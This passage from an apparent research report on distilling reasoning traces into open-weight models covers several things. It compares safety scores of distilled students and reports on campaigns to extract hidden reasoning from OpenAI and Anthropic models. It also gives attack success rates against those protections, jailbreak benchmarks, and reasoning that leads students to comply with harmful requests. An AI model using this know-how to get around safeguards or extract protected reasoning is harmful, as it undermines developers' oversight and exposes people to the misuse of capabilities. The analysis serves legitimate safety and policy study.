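With new traces, DeepSeek's Llama-8B produced valid reasoning in almost every response on all three tests. In chemistry, masking preserved valid reasoning in 54% to 62% of responses, no better than the 71% with an ordinary empty block and no masking, so the simplest fix for this model was to change the format. Masking also lowered the model's accuracy in school mathematics, including when it reasoned.

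No remedy worked for Olmo-3-7B. Its main problem was traces that broke off before the end, and new traces made this worse, leaving only 22% of its mathematics responses with valid reasoning. Most of the incomplete traces stopped before the length limit, so a longer limit would not have helped much.

The study covers small models and mainly one training set, though Twist and colleagues saw the same collapse in Qwen3-14B and after training Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code. It also measures only whether a trace is present and complete, not whether it is correct. The fragility offers little reassurance to a developer thinking about misuse, because it mostly affects people who retrain a model without checking whether it still reasons. Someone who wants to keep the reasoning can change the format, mask the loss or add new traces.

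### The early distilled models in 2026

By 2026, newer open models scored far higher than DeepSeek's early students. *First-step Evaluation Report* gives Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B 85.7% on AIME 2025 and 76.1% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored about 39% and 50% on those tests, and even its 70-billion-parameter student scored only 55.0% and 65.2%. The evaluation is small, but its scores for a DeepSeek model are within a point of Artificial Analysis's on both tests. The AIME 2025 problems were public before Qwen3.5 came out, so the newer model's score on that test may be inflated. The improvement extends to agent work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) gives Qwen3.5-9B an overall score of 42.7, compared with 39.5 for Qwen3-Coder, an earlier Alibaba model with 480 billion parameters.

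## Tests of dangerous capabilities and of refusals

A retrained model can become more dangerous by gaining abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or by refusing fewer harmful requests. The best direct evidence on capability is an internal OpenAI experiment on cyber tasks, and there is little on biology and chemistry. Researchers have tested refusals more widely, but have seldom compared a retrained model with the model it was made from.

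### OpenAI's experiment on cyber tasks

OpenAI described the experiment in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. The teacher, an "Astra-class" model comparable to the GPT-6 Astra released that September, performed programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one pretrained student on the results, one using the teacher's exact reasoning and the other using only what a user normally sees, which includes answers, tool use and short summaries of the reasoning. Both copies went through SFT and then a light round of RL.

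The scores below come from OpenAI's chart, as reproduced in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browser components. SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test. All scores are percentages at the largest inference budget OpenAI tried, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count of the model's output.

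| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after SFT | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after SFT | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

At this budget, exact reasoning helped on both tests, before and after RL. But with about 16,000 tokens, the RL-trained student that had learned from summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6% for the one that had learned from exact reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student trained on exact reasoning usually led after SFT, but after RL it led only at the maximum budget. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets", which makes it sound broader than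 it was.

Raising the budget from 16,000 to 520,000 tokens added 22 points to the ExploitBench score of the student trained on exact reasoning, and 8 points to the other student's. One plausible reason is that exact traces teach a student to work at length, and a small budget cuts that work short. A developer who tested both students only at the smaller budget would have wrongly concluded that the one trained on exact reasoning was less dangerous.

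RL also made more difference than the choice of traces. Withholding exact reasoning left the student trained on summaries with a lower score at the top budget, but after a short round of RL it beat the other student's pre-RL scores on both tests.

OpenAI concludes that enough exact reasoning, even from permitted tasks, can teach a model skills beyond those tasks, and that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capability. The results support this at the largest budget but count against it at smaller ones. OpenAI also has an interest in this conclusion because it already hides its models' reasoning from customers. It says it will repeat the experiment with other student models and training procedures. Outsiders cannot easily do so because they lack the hidden traces.

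Neither 日本時事新聞 nor OKDIARIO gives the student's score before any training, which is the most important missing figure. They also omit the student's size, the number of traces and the variation between runs. Without the starting score, the experiment shows how much exact reasoning added over summaries, but not how much distillation added in total. In the table, the student scored 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro after SFT on summaries, so that training cannot have raised its score by more than 1.5 points.

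### What a student can learn without the reasoning

An experiment on ordinary computer tasks provides starting scores. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on records of a teacher's actions, leaving the space for reasoning empty. In a second version, they added short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty space. Their main test, AppWorld, has a model carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps.

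| Student | Teacher and material | AppWorld, before | AppWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B, actions only | 7 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B, actions only | 12 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B, actions and summaries | 7 | 35 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna, visible outputs and summaries | 7 | 48 |

GPT-5.6 Luna is an OpenAI model that does not show its reasoning. Training on its visible output also raised the student model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 3% to 28%.

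Twist and colleagues found that training with an empty reasoning block can stop a model from reasoning at all. Kopiczko and colleagues' students still reasoned when thinking was switched on, which may be because a second loss penalised them for departing from their original behaviour on text they had written themselves. They reasoned in their own style but acted like the teacher.

None of these results comes from a cyber test, but finding and exploiting a flaw also takes many steps at a computer, and the students here made large gains in that kind of work without training on any exact traces. These students were Qwen3 models, which can already reason at length before any distillation, an advantage that OpenAI's student may have lacked.

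### Biology and chemistry

The usual benchmark for dangerous capabilities is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. The questions test background knowledge and are harmless in themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that models therefore rarely refuse to answer them, so a tester can measure a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse.

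To measure the effect of trace distillation, a tester would give the same questions to a released model before and after training it on the traces. Such published comparisons appear to be rare. Developers mostly report scores that rank finished models against each other. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, compares CWM, an open-weight model for programming, with three others.

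| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 86.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 64.6 |

Llama 4 Maverick did as well in biology as gpt-oss-120b, although only gpt-oss-120b writes long reasoning traces. This may mean that reasoning adds little on these questions, but the evidence is weak because the two models also differ in size, developer and pretraining. The biology set has 1,273 questions and a margin of error of about 2 points, so testing the same model before and after it is trained on reasoning traces could detect quite a small change.

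Half of one such comparison already exists. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a score of 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the biology questions, and DeepSeek's Llama-8B student comes from the same family. The Llama model's score fell to 46.3% on a checked subset in which it had to complete a statement without seeing the answer options. Much of the headline score therefore seems to come from choosing well among the options, and a student that reasons at length might score higher by getting better at that, without knowing any more biology.

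In the tests described earlier, distilled models improved on the science questions of GPQA Diamond but not on tests of medical or obscure factual knowledge. WMDP is closer to the tests of factual knowledge, so its scores might change little. That would be only weak reassurance, because practical laboratory work also depends on planning and troubleshooting, which multiple-choice questions don't measure.

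OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b as an adversary might and concluded that the model stayed below the company's "High" danger level in biology, chemistry and cyber (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). OpenAI tested the model against a threshold and did not measure what reasoning traces contribute.

These sources do not establish whether trace distillation makes an open model more useful for biological or chemical harm, or by how much. The cyber evidence cannot answer this question, because RL is easy to add when a computer can check whether an exploit works, and laboratory work has no such automatic check.

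### How often distilled models give harmful responses

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillation can copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures. Results in *SafeChain* (2025) make it possible to check this for DeepSeek's early students. Jiang, Xu and colleagues gave reasoning models 310 plainly harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 requests from WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests to get round refusals. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, with one response per request.

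| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek's Llama-8B | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek's Llama-70B | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| Sky-T1 (a later, "Flash" version) | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 97.1 | 64.0 |

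On plain requests, every student was far less safe than its teacher. Sky-T1 and QwQ are the clearest comparison, because both come from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and NovaSky trained the original Sky-T1 on QwQ's traces. QwQ gave safe responses to 97% of the requests and Sky-T1 to 51%. A model can evidently reason at length and still refuse, but a student does not learn its teacher's refusals from traces about mathematics and code. On the disguised requests, the gaps were much smaller, and DeepSeek's Llama-70B was slightly safer than R1.

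Repeating a request makes it more likely that at least one response will be unsafe. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses from Llama-70B to each of 60 StrongReject requests. Overall, 60% of the responses were safe, but all five were safe for only a third of the requests.

These figures are based on the reasoning as well as the answer. Across DeepSeek's models, 22% of StrongReject responses had a harmful trace followed by a safe answer, and these counted as unsafe. This is fair for an open-weight model, whose user can read the trace, but it makes the students look worse than a count of refusals would. The responses were labeled by Llama Guard, a safety classifier that agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 272 responses.

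DeepSeek's choice of data explains part of the gap between R1 and its students. R1 went through a second round of RL that included a safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts that annotators had labelled safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that no such safety training is documented for the students. The traces they were trained on also came from a version of R1 that had not yet gone through this second round.

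Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, from the company CTGT, found that DeepSeek's V4 Flash was heavily censored on questions sensitive in China. Models trained on its outputs to improve their financial reasoning showed the same level of censorship as the American model they started from. This too suggests that models do not pick up a teacher's refusals from traces on an unrelated subject, but CTGT sells work of this kind, so the result needs an outside check.

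### Compared with the models they were made from

A low safety score does not prove that distillation removed a model's safety training. All but one of DeepSeek's distilled models started from base models, which had no refusal training. The exception, Llama-70B, is the only one that Jiang and colleagues compared with the model it started from.

The researchers collected responses from both models and kept 350 pairs that the safety classifier had flagged. GPT-4o then judged which response in each pair was safer. It chose the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in 45.7% of pairs and apparently chose the distilled model in 32.3%. The rest were ties. Distillation made the model moderately less safe on this measure. The comparison leaves out requests on which neither model went wrong. If the pairs came from the 560 requests in the two tests, the net difference is about 47 requests, or 8% of the total.

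The same judge preferred the distilled model to the Llama 3.1 70B base model in 76.6% of cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the distilled model kept some of the safety training that Meta gave the instruct model.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared all six students with the models they were made from, using Chinese prompts. In apparent contrast to the previous study, it found that harmful responses became somewhat less common after distillation, though the students were 2.17% worse at identifying risky content. However, most of the original models were base models, whose behaviour can improve with almost any tuning towards helpful, orderly answers. Both studies fit a pattern in which a distilled model is safer than an untuned base model but less safe than an instruct model trained to refuse.

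When a developer publishes the base model as well as the instruct model, others can start their training from a model that was not trained to refuse.

### Is the reasoning to blame, or any fine-tuning?

Any further fine-tuning might have weakened the refusals, so reasoning may not be the cause. Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning does matter by changing the length of the student models' reasoning without retraining them.

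| Percentage of safe StrongReject responses | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | 36.4 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| No reasoning | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| A one-line trace | 94.2 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| Reasoning prolonged with "Wait" | 42.2 | 61.3 | 86.9 |

When the reasoning trace was left empty, the students responded safely almost every time. Part of this improvement comes from how safety was scored, since an empty trace cannot contain anything harmful. But across DeepSeek's models, about 36% of final answers were also unsafe with normal reasoning, and almost none were with an empty trace. The students had evidently learned to refuse harmful requests, but their reasoning often led them to comply.

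Lengthening the trace also raised the safety scores, especially for the largest model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the extra length lets a model reconsider where its reasoning is heading. Short traces helped less with disguised requests, where the one-line version raised Qwen-7B's score only from 49.6% to 64.0%.

The experiment shows that a distilled model's safety depends on how it reasons when someone uses it, but not what caused the loss of safety during training. To find the cause, researchers would have to repeat Huan and colleagues' comparison of long traces with short solutions, starting from an instruct model, and test for refusals. In that comparison, instruction-following fell just as far with short solutions as with long traces, so if refusals follow the same pattern, the traces would be only part of the cause.

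### Adding safety examples

Jiang and colleagues also tried to make two of the students safer. They took 50,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, had DeepSeek's Llama-70B respond to each one five times with full reasoning, and kept a prompt only if Llama Guard classified all five responses as safe. This left 40,000 examples for training, just over half of them harmless requests. For comparison, they trained the same students on the same prompts with safe answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that does not write reasoning traces.

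| Student and added training | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, none | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen-7B, safe answers only | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-7B, safe traces | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| Llama-8B, none | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama-8B, safe answers only | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama-8B, safe traces | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 40.5 |

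Training on plain safe answers made the students almost entirely safe but cut their programming score by more than half. Training on safe traces preserved the programming score and most of the mathematics score, but left 37% to 47% of responses unsafe. The plain answers may have worked partly by teaching the students to skip their reasoning. That would explain both the lower programming score and the near-perfect safety, which matches the safety scores with no reasoning.

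Even the modest gains from safe traces may be overstated, because the WildJailbreak test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, and Llama Guard both filtered the training examples and graded the results. On StrongReject, the more independent test, the student models improved by 16 to 17 points.

Flawed reasoning in the safe traces seems to be a large part of the problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on R1's own safe responses still produced harmful ones. It attributes this to five risky patterns in R1's reasoning. For example, R1 can give a safe answer without showing any awareness in its reasoning that the request is dangerous. Removing every example with one of these patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the paper recommends steering the teacher towards better reasoning while it writes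 the examples.

The Chinese study had more success. After its safety training, the six students' rate of harmful responses fell to 1.55%, compared with 5.58% for the models they were made from. Those rates are so much lower than the ones in *SafeChain* that the two tests clearly differ in difficulty, and the safety training might look less effective on StrongReject.

Whoever trains the student model decides whether to include safety examples. A company that distils a model for its customers has good reason to include them and to check that the model can still reason. Someone who wants a model that complies with harmful requests can leave them out, and the developer of the original weights cannot prevent this.

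## Which teachers' traces can be obtained

Training a released model on a stronger model's reasoning requires access to that reasoning. Open-weight reasoning models provide it freely, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the raw reasoning of their strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic say rivals have tried to collect it on a large scale.

### Open teachers and their licences

A developer that publishes a reasoning model's weights cannot hide the model's reasoning traces, because the model generates them as ordinary text on the user's machine. The licences of the best-known open teachers also let people train on these traces.

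DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything, including commercial use, and stated that people may distil the model. Alibaba released QwQ-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive. OpenAI hides the reasoning of its commercial models but released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. Four student models performed better after training on gpt-oss-120b's traces than on those of DeepSeek's updated R1.

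Stronger open teachers had appeared by late 2026. In September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were close together at the top of the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's general index. All three came out after Alibaba published Qwen2.5. According to an Anthropic post summarised in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model so far in cyber tasks.

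### Public trace datasets

Many people need no teacher at all, because others have already published the traces.

| Dataset | Traces | Main teacher | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 800 | R1 and two Qwen-based models | Mathematics |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | R1 | Mostly mathematics |
| Open R1's training set | 350,000 | R1 | Mathematics, code, science |
| OpenCodeReasoning | 735,000 | R1 | Code |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | Mathematics, code, science |
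| OpenMathReasoning | 3.2 million | R1 and QwQ-32B | Mathematics |

The two largest sets each contain more traces than DeepSeek's own unpublished set. All six sets mostly cover subjects with exam-style questions. Anyone who wants traces in another field has to find questions and run a teacher on them, but running the teacher is cheap. At $2 per GPU-hour, the OpenThoughts3 traces cost about 4 cents each to generate.

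It is hard to tell how many people use these sets. Hugging Face, which hosts most of them, publishes download counts, but these measure file requests, and one automated system can make thousands.

Published traces remain available after a company changes its policy. Muennighoff and colleagues collected the original s1 traces from a Google model that showed its reasoning. By the summer of 2026, Google was returning reasoning only in encrypted form, but anyone can still train on the s1 traces.

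Some public data also comes from newer closed models. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained Alibaba's published Qwen3.5-9B base model on 5,000 examples from a public collection of coding sessions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Wang treats the reasoning in these sessions as Fable's own, but also writes that no provider releases its models' real reasoning, so the collection may contain summaries.

For comparison, Wang trained the same student on reasoning and answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms Wang says allow this. The student scored 64.6% on HumanEval+, a programming test, after training on the Fable material and 47.0% after training on the Qwen material. This suggests the closed teacher was more useful than the permitted one. But Wang ran each version only once, and during training the Fable student's score fell from 66% to 34% before recovering, a bigger swing than the gap between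 the two students' scores.

### Why companies hide the reasoning

OpenAI says a model's intermediate steps are especially valuable for training another model because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic likewise calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for this purpose. Both companies say one reason they protect reasoning traces is that distilled models lack safeguards.

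The companies also have a commercial reason to hide the reasoning. Wang argues that the real effect is to keep competitors out. The companies' terms of use serve both motives. OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids this use without permission.

Anthropic also enforces this rule with software. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told about the switch.

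Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder but does not prevent it. Kopiczko and colleagues obtained large gains from the visible outputs and summaries of an OpenAI model. Researchers also report that reasoning reconstructed from visible answers is useful as training data.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic has published the largest figures, in three documents. The first is *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The second is its June letter to US senators, which Constantin (2026) covers in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The third is its September report, which Infobae covers in *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is one request to Claude and its response.

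| Period | Company accused | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Over 16 million |
| April to June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million |
| May to July 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million |
| May to July 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million |
| June to July 2026 | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million |
| 14 days in July 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million |

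The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals cannot be added. The counts overstate the supply of traces, because an exchange does not necessarily yield usable reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies, so some of the traffic served customers directly. Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders cannot check any of the totals.

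OpenAI's figures are much smaller, but they cover a narrower activity. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which it calls protected reasoning. The company says the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

The activity began in early July and peaked on the 24th and 25th, with 16,000 requests from about 4,000 users. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution and declined to share more, citing security.

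OpenAI did not report how many attempts succeeded either, and described them as "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Even a low success rate could matter, because one success in every 16 requests would have given the operators as many traces as s1 used, although s1's questions were carefully chosen.

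On 20 November OpenAI added that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that such activity had increased significantly over the summer. This time it named DeepSeek as well as people linked to Moonshot, OKDIARIO reports.

### Evidence from outside the companies

In early July 2026, a group of independent researchers recovered some hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, confirming that it was exposed. The group reported the weakness to the companies, and after they acknowledged the report, the same attacks no longer worked. On 30 September the group reported that it could still recover reasoning from two newer OpenAI models. These tests show that someone could have collected the traces, but they don't identify who did.

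TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study in which researchers gave 1% of a passage of Claude's reasoning to Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3's own reasoning and answer then moved clearly towards Claude's style and vocabulary. In the most extreme case, K3 was a million times more likely than the next closest model to reproduce a particular passage of Claude's or GPT's reasoning. Moonshot probably trained on text of this sort, but the study cannot show whether that text came from a covert campaign or from transcripts that users had posted online.

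The US government has sided with the companies. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of obtaining billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Billions of tokens would be enough for a training set about the size of DeepSeek's, if they were of the right quality.

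### Replies and defences of distillation

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied from his company. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's claims.

Chinese officials discussed the matter with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times.

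The dispute is about permission, concealment and scale, and few people on either side object to the technique itself. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and says leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The three US agencies also call it legitimate. Wang goes further, arguing that the field has always advanced by training models on other models' output and that the only question is whether someone obtained the data legally.

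Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American companies. Two people familiar with the developers' work disputed this and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too. Neither side offered a measurement. Controlled experiments on small student models cannot settle the question, because they do not show how much one part of the training data contributed to a large new model's ability.

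### Whether the new defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites "early evidence" that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company says the number of reasoning tokens they extract has fallen by the same proportion. It also claims that its classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of requests, and says it has turned away significant revenue by blocking the traffic.

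Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, so the true drop may be smaller. The remaining supply could also be large. If the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba fell by 90 to 99%, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain, and even 1.5 million is more than DeepSeek's whole training set.

OpenAI tested its defences by attacking its own models with automated systems. Attacks aimed at reasoning from an earlier request succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

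These results are much better, but a company's own test cannot include methods that nobody there has thought of. An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by sending more requests. If 0.9% of requests succeeded, 100,000 requests would yield about 900 traces, slightly more than LIMO used. The companies therefore also need to limit accounts, which both say they do.

### Old weights and new models

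Most of the reported campaigns were for training new models rather than retraining released ones. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that Zhipu wanted it for its GLM models. In October 2026 The Information, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, to train their latest models, V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the report is right, the two companies used GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train competing models within two months of its release.

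The clearest case of retraining a published model comes from Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and training Qwen2.5-72B on the result. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-72B two months earlier, and R1 did not yet exist. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

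The other papers that Reuters describes used teachers that do not write long reasoning traces. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, and a later project had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents. The 300 records show that training on American models' output is common in China, but not how many projects used reasoning traces or how many of those retrained an older open model.

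Data collected for a new model can still eventually affect older ones. When a company publishes a model's weights, that model becomes an open teacher, and anyone can use its visible reasoning to retrain a model from 2024. Abilities the open teacher learned from a closed model could then reach the older model, even if the person retraining it never contacts OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some of the benefit may be lost when the teacher is itself a distilled model. Wang reports that many model developers believe students of such teachers tend to get stuck in loops while reasoning, and saw this in the student trained on Qwen3.8-Max. That is only one student, though, and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B helped generate the LIMO traces, which worked well.

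## What the gains imply for release margins

When Alibaba published Qwen2.5 in September 2024, the 32-billion-parameter instruct model solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek's retrained version of the same network solved about 22. Published weights can't be taken back, so a developer who wants a model to stay below some capability level has to allow for such gains before release. The right margin depends on how much of this jump an evaluator could have foreseen and how likely another like it is.

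### What an evaluator could have measured in September 2024

In the simplest test, running the instruct model as released, it scored 26.7%. An evaluator could also have sampled 64 answers to each problem and taken the most common one, but Muennighoff and colleagues later found that this still scored lower than s1-32B, which reached 56.7% with budget forcing.

Pass@k would have been a better warning. Given enough attempts, the original Qwen models could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that their RL-trained versions could. Anyone could have run that test in September, and it would have shown that the models sometimes reached the right answers, but not which of those rare successes could become common with training.

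A trial of trace distillation in September would probably have misled the evaluator, who could have concluded that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had little left to gain. OpenAI previewed o1 that month but hid its reasoning, and Alibaba didn't release QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote out its full reasoning, until November. Most of the worked solutions available in September were short, and in later experiments, training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short solutions lowered its scores.

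RL needed no teacher, and DeepSeek had already published its RL algorithm. DeepSeek later used RL to bring the Qwen2.5-32B base model to 47.0%, so a similar run would have revealed less than half of the jump. But a cautious evaluator would have tried such an expensive method on a smaller model first, and might well have stopped after failures like those *DeepSeek-R1* reports from early trials.

The clearest warning came from two OpenAI models' scores on the same exam, 44.6% for o1-preview and 70.0% for the smaller o1-mini. These scores showed how much training could improve a model at contest mathematics, but OpenAI had not published its method, so it remained unclear whether an open 32-billion-parameter model could learn to do as well.

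### How little computing the jump took

A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes. Retraining leaves $N$ unchanged, so the share of computing is simply the share of tokens. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for the pretraining of the Qwen2.5 series. DeepSeek's training set holds about 4.3 billion, and each student went through it two or three times.

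| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| DeepSeek's traces, 2 to 3 epochs | 8.6 to 12.9 billion | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| s1's traces, 5 epochs | 23.5 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00013% |

The s1 row counts only the tokens in the traces, so the final answers would add a little. As a rough check, s1's training time of 26 minutes on 16 chips implies about 180 trillion operations per second per chip, which is believable for an H100. At that speed, DeepSeek's run on this student would have taken about 2,500 to 3,800 GPU-hours, or $5,000 to $8,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The run would have cost more with less efficient software.

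Suppose a regulator required a new safety assessment only when someone retrained a model with at least 1% of its original training compute. DeepSeek's run used at most 1/14 of that amount, and s1's used less than 1/7,000. A limit low enough to cover s1 would also cover anyone who fine-tuned the model on 25 million tokens of customer-service records.

Compute is a poor guide here because it depends on how much text a model processes, not on what the text contains. Traces concentrate training on decisions the model rarely made before, such as starting to recheck its work. In DeepSeek's own comparison, the RL run generated and scored over 5 million attempts and gained about 20 points, while the distilled student trained on at most 2.4 million examples and gained 46.

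The Frontier Model Forum correctly says that a student's capability depends partly on how many outputs its trainers can get from the teacher and how much computing power they have. But a thousand outputs and an afternoon of computing were enough to give a 32-billion-parameter student half of DeepSeek's gain.

### What the sum leaves out

These figures exclude the teacher. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1 and its forerunner, R1-Zero, and creating the fine-tuning data took a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at rental prices. Creating the data took only 5,000 of those hours.

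Even that total excludes the pretraining of V3, the model R1 was built on. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, almost as many as the pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B. With V3's pretraining included, the compute behind the jump would be nearly 100% of the student's original compute instead of 0.07%.

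The larger figure helps explain why nobody outside a few companies could have produced the jump in September 2024. The next person needs only the smaller amount, because DeepSeek used one set of traces for all six of its student models and others have since published their own. A compute limit could also count the teacher's training, but it would then treat anyone who downloaded a free dataset as if they had trained R1.

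### Fine-tuning before release

Developers can set a margin in several ways. The most direct is to train the model on the best available traces before release, as an outsider would, and test the result. In the Qwen case, this would have failed in September because there was no suitable teacher, but it would have worked by January.

A developer with a stronger unreleased model may have an advantage over outsiders. By training on that model's traces, it can estimate what outsiders may be able to do once teachers of the same quality become public. The developer should also try more than one teacher, since students improved less from Claude's traces than from R1's, even though Claude scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond.

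One trial gives only a lower bound on the gain, since another team may get more from the same model, as NVIDIA did with Llama 3.1 8B. A small trial is also less informative for a small student model than for a large one.

### Adding an allowance from past gains

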